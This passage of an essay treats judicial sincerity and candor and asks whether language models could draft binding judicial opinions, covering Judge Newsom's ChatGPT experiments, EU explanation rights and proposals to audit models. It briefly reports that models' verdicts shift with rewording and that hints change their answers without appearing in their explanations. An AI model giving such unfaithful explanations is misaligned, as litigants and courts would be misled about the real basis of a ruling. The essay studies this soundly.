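Compromise is a more ordinary reason for holding back. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at a younger age than men, Justice William Brennan wanted courts to test sex discrimination as strictly as race discrimination. He couldn't get five votes for that, so he wrote an opinion adopting an intermediate test. Fallon finds no breach of duty, because Brennan believed that the law required a test at least as strict as the one he adopted. Brennan also wrote that earlier cases had established the new test, although none had stated it. Fallon excuses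 this too, because he thinks lawyers expect judges to describe precedents generously. That defense works for lawyers, but other readers could easily have taken Brennan at his word.

If an opinion contains one reason a judge accepts and another she thinks is wrong, Schwartzman would have her refuse to sign the part giving the second reason, even if that splits the court. Fallon would let her sign it as long as the reasons she accepts adequately support the result.

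Judges can also avoid insincerity by giving no reasons. In a 2015 article comparing American and European courts, the law professor Mathilde Cohen emphasizes that federal courts have no general obligation to explain themselves. The Supreme Court almost never says why it declines to hear a case. This silence deceives nobody, but it leaves the loser with no reasoning to examine. *Insincere Rules* identifies a temptation to be insincere that has little to do with collegiality. Courts depend on others to enforce their decisions, and may announce rules they don't really want in order to get the conduct they do want. For instance, a court that wants landlords to return deposits within thirty days, and expects them to be late, might announce a limit of twenty.

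Scott Altman's *Beyond Candor* (1990) recounts how the realists urged judges to recognize and disclose their motives. Altman suggests instead that judges may do better if they don't examine their motives too closely. A judge who believes that she can and does decide almost every case by following the law will try to live up to that belief, because her self-esteem depends on it. If introspection convinced her that the law settles much less than she thought, she might feel freer to do as she liked. A judge who is wrong about herself can still report her reasons honestly, so Altman isn't recommending lies.

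Heriot (1991), in *Way Beyond Candor*, asked whether this theory contains the seeds of its own rejection. It may well, because a judge who is persuaded by Altman can no longer hold the useful false belief. Altman's argument also preserves judges' sincerity but makes their explanations less faithful, because the more firmly a judge believes that only the law influences her, the less likely she is to notice when something else does.

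### *Bush v. Gore*

It is easy to accuse judges of insincerity and very hard to prove it. In December 2000, five Supreme Court justices ended Florida's recount of presidential votes, giving George W. Bush the presidency. In an unsigned majority opinion, they reasoned that officials were treating voters unequally by applying different standards to similar ballots. They added that the Court's consideration was "limited to the present circumstances".

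Some critics claimed that the justices in the majority did not believe in the broad reading of equal protection they had relied on. Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor, accused them of violating principles they still held and would apply in other cases. Neither Fallon nor Schwartzman takes a position on whether the accusation is correct, but Fallon says the justices should be ashamed if it is.

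The sentence limiting the ruling looks bad, since someone who believes in a principle should be willing to apply it to the next election. But courts often write narrowly, and these justices had only days to work out how far the principle went. Two of the dissenters also thought that the differing standards raised a constitutional problem, so a justice could find the argument credible without wanting Bush to win. Justices who did want him to win may have come to find it convincing for that reason, which would make them biased but sincere.

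The case also bears on Idleman's worry. In 2008 Schwartzman cited research finding that the ruling had not undermined public confidence in the Court, although critics had predicted that such a divided decision would do lasting damage. A court can apparently survive open disagreement, and perhaps also the suspicion that its stated reasons were not its real ones.

### Hunches, biases and what the experiments show

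To be sincere, a judge must believe that her reasons justify the ruling, but those reasons need not have produced it. This duty is therefore compatible with much of what the realists described, as the table shows by applying the three grades to four judges.

| Judge | Believes what she writes | Doesn't knowingly mislead | Discloses all she thinks relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a hunch, then finds reasons she believes and would have changed her mind without them | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether she thinks the hunch relevant |
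| Leaves out her preferred ground to keep a panel together | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dislikes the landlord without knowing it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writes findings of fact she disbelieves so that one side wins | No | No | No |

The judge did little wrong by starting with a hunch, since her reasons led her to keep the result. Her position would be worse if she knew that she would have ruled for the tenant whatever the email precedent held. She might still believe that the precedent justified the ruling, which is all that sincerity requires, but she would be letting readers think she had relied on it to decide the case.

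The judge who doesn't recognize her dislike of the landlord meets even the strictest standard of candor, because every standard depends on what she believes her reasons are, and she is mistaken about them. Fallon notes that motivated reasoning often works unconsciously, so he asks judges only for a conscientious effort. Under his ideal of searching inquiry, she would also ask whether she would have ruled the same way for a polite landlord, but she might sincerely answer yes and be wrong.

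We can therefore learn little about judges' sincerity from most experiments on them. The judges in the war-crimes appeal who didn't mention the defendant's character may not have realized that it affected their decisions. The experiments on sympathy and politics compared rulings and didn't collect written opinions. Dan Simon and Keith Holyoak's libel experiment is more relevant to sincerity, because the students' own views shifted toward whatever supported their verdict. If judges are similar, they generally believe the reasons they write, so they aren't lying, but their confidence should carry less weight as evidence.

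The Chinese judges who read a precedent but didn't cite it are harder to classify. Some must have known that it had influenced them and deliberately withheld that reason. But Chinese lawyers know the rule against citing ordinary precedents, so they wouldn't take the omission as a denial that the precedent had influenced the judge.

The best evidence of insincerity is still private testimony, such as the trial judge's admission to Jerome Frank, or the historical record on Reed. This evidence shows that judges sometimes sign what they don't believe, but not how often. Their motives also vary. Cox's invented judge, for example, conceals a coin toss because he is trying to get the law right. The political scientist Martin Shapiro went much further and wrote in 1994 that "lying is the nature of the judicial activity", because courts make policy and must always deny it. This would be true only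 if judges knew their denials were false, and Altman's account gives some reason to doubt that they do.

### Whether a model can be sincere

Schwartzman's definition allows for statements that are neither sincere nor insincere. For example, someone who mixes up two justices' names in a heated argument might say that one is always mistaken when she means the other. She hasn't lied, because she didn't intend to say it. If language models have no beliefs or intentions, everything they write is of this kind. A model's opinion would then be neither sincere nor a lie, whether or not it was faithful, and no improvement in accuracy would let the model fulfil a duty of sincerity.

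Some philosophers would say a model has beliefs if it had stable internal states that guided what it wrote across many situations. On that view, researchers could look for something like insincerity by asking a model in a neutral setting whether the email precedent covers text messages, then checking whether it asserts the opposite when told to justify a ruling for the landlord. A mismatch would be hard to interpret, because models often change their answers when someone rewords a question. The model may not have had a settled view on the question.

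Another response is to ask what purpose sincerity serves and whether something else could serve it. Later courts and critics need to know that the stated reasons governed the result, so that refuting a reason would change the ruling and a new case with the same features would be decided the same way. A model whose answers reliably followed from its stated reasons would meet that need, whether or not it believed anything. It would serve them better than the judge with the hidden dislike, whose sincerity does not help a lawyer predict her next decision.

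This seems right for the practical arguments, but it sets a condition that current models haven't been shown to meet. Swapping the legal authority in a question often left the models' verdicts unchanged, and hints often changed their answers without appearing in their explanations.

The argument from respect is harder to apply to machines. A machine could give the tenant reasons she can understand and challenge, which may be all the argument requires. But if it also requires someone to take responsibility for those reasons, a machine can't meet it, because nobody can shame a model or hold it to its word. A judge who signs a model's draft does take responsibility, because she adopts its statements as her own. She must therefore believe them, which she can hardly do without checking the cases the draft cites and asking whether its argument persuades her.

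### Judge Newsom and the trampoline

Whether she must also tell readers about the model depends on the grade of candor required. The best-known disclosure so far is Judge Kevin Newsom's concurring opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), decided by the federal appeals court that covers Alabama. James Snell, a landscaper, had installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's yard. A girl was hurt on it, her family sued, and Snell's insurer refused to defend him. His policy covered landscaping, so the parties argued about whether installing the trampoline counted as landscaping.

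Newsom wrote that he had found no clear answer in dictionary definitions, and that the trampoline in the photographs didn't look much like landscaping to him. Partly in frustration and partly as a lark, he wondered aloud to a law clerk what ChatGPT would say. ChatGPT answered that installing an in-ground trampoline could be part of landscaping, and Google's chatbot gave the same answer. He printed the questions and answers.

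None of this affected the outcome. Snell had said in his insurance application that his work did not include installing recreational equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy. All three judges ruled against him on that ground. Newsom joined the court's opinion in full and wrote separately to propose that judges consider using language models as one aid to finding the ordinary meaning of words. He argued that the models learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing and that anyone can use them cheaply. He also warned that they produce made-up information, may underrepresent people who write little online, and could tempt lawyers and judges to keep rephrasing a question until they get the answer they want. Publishing the questions was partly a safeguard against such rephrasing.

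By the standards of the candor literature, Newsom did more than he had to. Leaving out ChatGPT would not have misled anyone about the basis of the judgment, because Snell would have lost whatever it answered. For the same reason, Newsom risked little by disclosing it. A judge whose mind a chatbot had changed would have more reason to disclose that and more to fear from doing so. If she left it out and let readers think she had found the meaning in a dictionary, she would breach even Shapiro's modest duty.

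Newsom expected many readers to condemn his proposal as "heresy", but the response was more mixed. The following year, judges on both sides of *Ross*, the case about the dog in the hot car, openly discussed ChatGPT's answers. The most damaging criticism rests on the finding that a model's answer about what a legal text means can depend on the format of the question. A judge can therefore report her question and the model's answer honestly and still give readers a poor idea of the answer she would have got if she had asked in another way.

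Newsom himself tried to address part of this problem later in 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*, where he considered whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him. He asked three models what the phrase means, ten times each, and reported that the answers varied in wording and detail but largely agreed. Repeating a question shows how much the answers vary from run to run, but not how they would change if the question were worded differently. A judge who wants to disclose what a model contributed would therefore also have to report any other wordings she tried.

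## Whether published reasons bind later decisions and expose judges to criticism

Even when judges are mistaken or silent about what led to their decisions, lawyers quote their published opinions, later courts follow them and critics challenge them. This suggests a stronger reply to the parity argument than the duty of candor does. Even a rationalization may limit what the court can do next and give its opponents something to criticize. If so, an opinion is useful whatever caused the decision, and defenders of AI judges would have to show that a machine's reasons are useful in the same way.

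### How a reason commits the court that gives it

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in the article *Giving Reasons* (1995), and again in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), that the reasons a court gives bear on how it should decide later cases. He observes that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. A court that gives a reason likewise takes a position on cases it has not yet seen. Schauer compares this to making a promise. Other people rely on what the court said, so it ought to follow its reason in later cases unless something outweighs it.

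In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), for example, the US Supreme Court struck down a state law against contraceptives. It could have held only that states may not ban contraceptives, but it reasoned that such laws invade privacy. Lawyers then relied on privacy in cases that were not about contraception, most famously in *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision on abortion.

A judge can bind herself in this way even with a reason that had little to do with her decision. Suppose the landlord in the invented deposit case appeals, and the judge who writes the appeals court's opinion dislikes him. She wants the tenant to win, so she writes that any message counts as notice in writing once the other party has read it. A year later, a property company texts an 81-year-old tenant that her lease will end in sixty days. Her lease also requires notice in writing, and she reads the text but never receives a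 letter. The judge sympathizes with her, but under the judge's own rule the company gave valid notice, and the tenant has to move out.

Although the rule was a rationalization in the landlord's case, it determined the outcome of the later case, where the judge would otherwise have ruled for the tenant. An opinion can therefore contain a false account of why one party lost and still be an accurate guide to how later cases will be decided.

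The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* helps explain this by distinguishing two kinds of authority. A past decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which the court made it, such as who the judges were and what evidence they had, are good grounds for thinking it correct. Anyone who learned that dislike of a landlord had produced the rule about messages would have less reason of this kind to trust it. But a precedent also has practical authority, which means that later courts have to follow it even if they doubt that it is right, so learning about the dislike would not release them from the rule.

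Commitment to published reasons restrains some biases much better than others. A judge who favors one tenant cannot know whom her rule will help next, but one who favors tenants in general can often choose a rule that mostly helps them. If tenants sent the disputed message in 30 of the next 40 cases and landlords in the other 10, a rule that such messages count would give her 30 results she likes and 10 she doesn't.

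Publishing reasons also does little to constrain findings of fact, where Jerome Frank thought trial judges had the most freedom. If a judge writes that she did not believe a landlord's testimony, that does not commit her to believing or disbelieving the next landlord.

### Ways out of a commitment

Schauer gives an example of a court that did not follow its stated reason in later cases. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court refused to let state courts enforce private agreements not to sell homes to Black buyers. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection restrains only the state, but the Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes state action when state courts enforce it. Applied literally, that reasoning would also have covered a restaurant owner who had the police remove Black customers for trespassing. When such cases reached the Court in the 1960s, it avoided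 mentioning *Shelley*.

Courts more often avoid a precedent by distinguishing it, which means finding a difference that makes its rule inapplicable. The judge who pities the 81-year-old tenant could write that taking away someone's home requires more formality than giving up a rental. This argument is respectable, but like every such distinction, it gives a new reason that commits her in later cases. She would have to side with the next tenant who gets such a text, however unpleasant he is. Over time, though, a court that has made many exceptions can cite a case for almost any result, as Llewellyn taught his students.

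Schauer thinks that a lawyer who has to explain away a court's words starts at a disadvantage, but he concedes that judges tend to call an earlier statement part of the holding when they want to follow it and dicta when they do not. In a 2007 Supreme Court case about race and school assignments, the majority and the dissenters each accused the other of relying on dicta. The weak effect of precedent in Spamann and colleagues' experiments also suggests that the disadvantage may be small when no higher court will review the decision.

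A court can also state a reason so loosely that it commits itself to little. *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?* (Stevens, 2020) discusses *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), in which California's Supreme Court let a mother sue for the shock of seeing a car kill her daughter. The court listed factors for later judges to weigh, including how near the parent was to the accident, but didn't say how near was near enough. Justice Burke attacked this vagueness in his dissent. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Stevens cites, would agree with Burke, since he argues that courts always have a duty to formulate a general norm. In 1989 the same court replaced the factors with firm requirements.

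Federal appeals courts can avoid commitment by issuing an "unpublished" opinion. Anyone can now read these opinions, and lawyers can cite them, but the courts do not treat them as binding precedent. According to Patricia Wald's figures, they made up about three-quarters of opinions in 1994. Schauer defends the practice because the parties get their reasons and the court keeps its freedom. He adds that appeals rose by 110% between 1986 and 2008 while the number of judges rose by 15%, or about 83% more appeals per judge. The practice is a sensible way to manage a court's workload, but by defending it on these grounds, Schauer concedes that the argument from commitment does not apply to most of what these courts write.

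A court can overrule itself, as the Supreme Court did in 2022 when it overruled *Roe* after forty-nine years. A panel of a federal appeals court has less freedom, because it normally has to follow an earlier panel's published opinion even if its members would have decided otherwise. A trial judge's opinion binds no other judge. Published opinions therefore bind their own court most strongly in the middle of the hierarchy.

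### How critics use an opinion

Published reasons also give outsiders something to check. Kochan (2026) argues in *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving* that they create a record against which people can measure an authority's later conduct. His main example is the Declaration itself, whose signers submitted their complaints about the king to "a candid world". Congress voted for independence on July 2, 1776, two days before it approved the text that gave the reasons. Critics could still challenge those reasons, and John Lind, a pamphleteer working for the British government, answered the charges one by one.

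Critics would treat the appeals judge's opinion about text messages in much the same way. A dissenting colleague could object that the landlord in the earlier email case had given out an address for notices, but this one never gave out a number. The landlord's lawyer could repeat the objection when asking the state's highest court to reverse, and later courts could use it to narrow the rule. A law professor who read thirty of the judge's opinions might notice a pattern that no single opinion would reveal, that she is strict about notices from landlords and relaxed about notices from tenants. If the judge had to stand for re-election, a newspaper might report the pattern.

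Criticism of a published opinion can work quickly. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that public schools could expel Jehovah's Witnesses for refusing to salute the flag. Newspapers and law reviews attacked the majority opinion, using arguments from the lone dissent. Two years later, three justices who had joined the majority said they now thought the decision was wrong. In 1943 the Court overruled it by six to three, in an opinion that answered the earlier opinion's main reasons one by one. The new majority would have lost without the three who changed their minds. Those justices may have been reacting to the mobs that had attacked Witnesses after the first ruling, but lawyers who wanted the ruling overturned at least knew from the published opinion which arguments they had to defeat.

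Katz and Zamir mention this accountability and the discipline of writing as ways written reasons might hold judges to the law. The accountability is stronger for judges with more to lose. A trial judge risks reversal, and a judge who hopes for promotion risks hostile questions at a confirmation hearing. Many state judges can lose an election, while federal judges, who hold office for life, have much less to fear.

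If critics refute a judge's stated argument, the judge can look for another, and an appeals court can uphold a ruling on a ground the trial judge never mentioned. Criticism of opinions therefore corrects bad legal arguments better than it exposes hidden influences, unless those influences leave a pattern across many cases.

### A judge who told a newspaper that he used AI

Critics may not see that a judge has used AI. On February 12, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* reproduces a passage from the opinion by Judge Edith Jones. She noted that the trial judge had given the *Wall Street Journal* an interview about using AI to help with parts of a Texas election law case, but wrote, "Whether it was this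 case is uncertain." Quoting a senator, she warned that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", and added that the public must not come to think that federal judges outsource their judgment to it.

The three appeal judges reviewing this judge's work could not tell whether he had used AI in it. They knew that he used AI only because he had talked to a reporter. The passage does not identify any mistake that the AI caused, so he may have used it carefully. Another trial judge who reads the passage might conclude that it is safest to use AI and keep quiet. Such criticism protects the reputation of the courts, but it may discourage the openness that criticism depends on.

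### The duty to state reasons when a judge uses AI

If every judge had to disclose using AI, nobody would gain by keeping quiet. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) explains that European law goes part of the way toward requiring this. The European Convention on Human Rights gives litigants a right to a reasoned judgment, so judges must answer the arguments that could decide the case. The European Court of Human Rights mainly checks that judges have given reasons, not whether the reasons are correct. It has not yet decided what this right requires of a judge who uses AI.

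The European Union also gives people rights to an explanation of decisions that involve AI. Its data protection law covers decisions that a machine makes alone, and the EU's highest court held in 2025 that the main purpose of this right is to let people contest the decision. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers systems that help judges research the facts or interpret the law, and it lets people affected by a decision ask for a meaningful explanation of the part the system played. The Act also requires disclosure of some machine-written text, except when a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. A judge who reads and signs a model's draft would probably fall within this exception.

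A stricter duty to state reasons could require a judge to disclose whether she used an AI system, at what stage, and how much of its text she kept. It could also require her to explain how the system works. The disclosure would help a losing party more than the explanation would, because it would show him which parts of the opinion to check for invented cases or borrowed arguments.

Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish explanations of a system in general, which can include the results of audits and tests, from explanations of a particular output. A Brazilian system called INACIA gives the second kind. It sorts cases by whether they have a basis in law and writes specific reasons for each classification. Such reasons may be only a plausible story about what the system did, even if they sound more useful to someone who wants to appeal. A general test report might help the landlord more. If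 it showed that the program changed its ruling in 15% of cases when the parties' arguments switched places, he could cite that figure on appeal.

### Whether a model's opinion could bind a court

A court could publish an opinion that a model wrote, let the loser appeal, and require later courts to follow it. The opinion's force as precedent would not depend on who wrote it, just as it does not now depend on whether the judge or her clerk wrote the draft. If judges' opinions serve a public function that a model's could not, the difference must come from who has to follow the reasons, who is accountable for them, and whether criticism changes the next decision.

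A model does not automatically remember its earlier opinions, so someone has to put them in the file for the next case, and the model has to apply them. GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than the federal judges did in the war-crimes appeal. But in other tests, swapping the legal authority in a question left many models' verdicts unchanged, so a court could not assume that a model would follow the reasons in its earlier opinions.

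The court could test this by having the model write an opinion in favor of a sympathetic tenant, then giving it a case in which the same rule favors an unsympathetic company. Suppose the company wins 50% of the runs when the earlier opinion is left out of the file and 90% when it is included. The opinion has then raised the win rate by 40 percentage points for a party the model might otherwise have ruled against. A model that passed such tests could be more firmly bound by its earlier reasons than a judge skilled at distinguishing precedents.

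Commitment also influences judges before they write. Schauer notes that a court may give a narrow reason because a broad one would restrict it in cases it cannot foresee. An appeals judge who expects to be bound by her rule about messages has reason to think about elderly tenants before she publishes it. A model has no career, so it lacks this reason for care. Court staff could make up for this by having the model generate a hundred cases that its rule would cover and revising the rule if the results looked unjust. That might work better than a judge's foresight, since Schauer has also worried that the dispute in front of a judge distorts her picture of other disputes.

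### The case against models in chambers

In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. They are replying to Judge Newsom's experiments with ChatGPT and to writers who go further, such as Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer who gave Claude entire case files and had it write judicial opinions.

In their view, such methods have to bridge two gaps. The first is a reliability gap, because small changes to a model's prompt or settings can flip its answer. They compare current practice to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. The second is an epistemic gap, because even a perfectly stable answer may measure the wrong thing. For example, no one could learn how hot the sun is from a flawless survey of breakfast cereal buyers.

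Their argument bears on criticism because they separate the work of legal reasoning from the text it produces. Readers have taken a persuasive opinion as a sign that somebody worked through the law. A model can produce equally persuasive text without that work, so persuasive writing is no longer good evidence that anyone did it. A losing party would have to check every step of a fluent opinion without knowing whether anybody already had.

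A realist would answer that opinions were never good evidence of how judges reasoned. Grimmelmann and colleagues write that society accepts opinions because they represent a principled path from legal sources to a conclusion, but Hutcheson denied following such a path in hard cases. Schauer also thinks many opinions support decisions that judges reached on other grounds. This reply weakens the contrast between judges and models, but it does not address the reliability gap, which concerns whether the ruling would stay the same if someone reworded the question. It also overlooks that a judge with a hunch sometimes fails to find real authorities to support it.

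Grimmelmann and colleagues take no position on whether a machine could have moral faculties, and they allow that further research might bridge both gaps. They claim that judging is a social process and that it must meet certain standards of rationality to make the use of power legitimate. They also cite Bridget Dooling, who argues that officials have a "duty to reason" that limits what they may delegate to AI or to other people. In her view, a judge who leaves opinions to a clerk is also at fault.

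A judge and a model differ most clearly when an opinion turns out to be wrong. The judge who wrote it reads the reversal, and her colleagues know the opinion was hers. If an appeals court reversed a model, the embarrassment would fall on whoever had bought or configured it, perhaps an administrator whom no litigant can question. This is partly why Eric Posner wishes for a human he could argue with. A legislature could make a named judge answer for every opinion a model produced, but her name would mean little if she had to sign 5,000 a year.

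### Rational institutions and intuitive judges

The idea that an opinion can be useful whatever caused it fits a more radical view of how law becomes rational. In *A New Perspective on Law's Rationality*, Brożek (2023) proposes that rationality lies in the social and physical environment and not in people's minds, though he offers this as a bold hypothesis, not a finished theory. On his account, all decisions are intuitive, even when someone consciously works through past tax cases or a geometrical proof. Years of approval and disapproval have taught lawyers which answers are acceptable in their environment and how to present those answers as if they had deduced them. He therefore thinks Hutcheson was wrong to confine the hunch to difficult cases. Judges also decide easy cases by intuition, but they do not notice because the answer fits existing law so quickly.

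This hypothesis is useful to defenders of AI judges. If a judge contributes only trained intuition, while precedent, appeals and criticism make the results rational, a model might replace her in the same institutions without loss. If the model's stated reasons did not reflect how it reached a decision, that would matter no more than it does with a human judge.

But their opponents can also use the hypothesis. Institutions can improve judges' intuitions because judges keep learning from disapproval throughout their careers, whereas a model usually stays the same until somebody changes it. Brożek also thinks institutions become rational through variation and selection, as people try different things and the ones that work survive. If fifty judges read a tenancy statute in several ways, the higher courts can choose among those readings, but a single model that decides every case may give them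 only one.

It is hard to know what evidence would count against Brożek's hypothesis. In Zhuang Liu's experiments, judges who wrote their reasons before sentencing gave less biased sentences, which seems to show that deliberate reasoning matters. Brożek could reply that the requirement to write is part of the environment. Neither side in the dispute over AI judges needs to go as far as he does, because institutions can correct a judge's reasoning even if she does some of it herself.

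### Updating and auditing a model

Defenders can say that criticism would correct a model more effectively than it corrects judges. If an appeals court found a mistake, engineers could update the model and the correction would apply to every later case, whereas a judge may never read the opinion that reverses another judge. Grimmelmann and colleagues cite Cary Coglianese and Lavi Ben Dor for the related hope that machine learning could reduce the inconsistencies in human judgment.

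Updating a model creates its own problems. Training it to accept notice by text message could also change how it reads filing deadlines, so engineers would have to rerun many old cases after each change. Somebody must also decide which criticisms deserve a correction. An appeals court does this in public and gives its reasons. If a company's staff did it privately, they would be settling questions of law with less exposure to criticism than the judges they replaced. Frequent updates would also make past opinions less binding, because a landlord who relied on last year's opinion might face a model that reads it differently.

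Defenders can also point to audits, which run the counterfactual test on a large number of case files. If changing an irrelevant detail never changes the ruling, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of such changes is below about

r = 3 / n

where n is the number of files. With 300 files, the limit is 1%, and with 10,000 it is 0.03%. In a court that hears 200,000 cases a year, even the lower figure leaves room for as many as 60 rulings that depend on the detail. The calculation also assumes that the test files resemble the court's real cases.

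Within those limits, an audit can find influences that readers of opinions can hardly ever prove. The professor with thirty opinions may suspect that a judge punishes rude landlords, but an auditor can rewrite the rude letters politely and measure the effect on a model's rulings. Her results describe landlords in general, while the landlord who lost wants to know about his own case. A court could let him rerun it several times with the original letters and several times with polite ones, to allow for ordinary variation. If politeness changed the usual result, he would have a ground for appeal that no litigant before a human judge can obtain. The court would have to keep the exact version of the model that ruled against him, because an updated version would be a different program.
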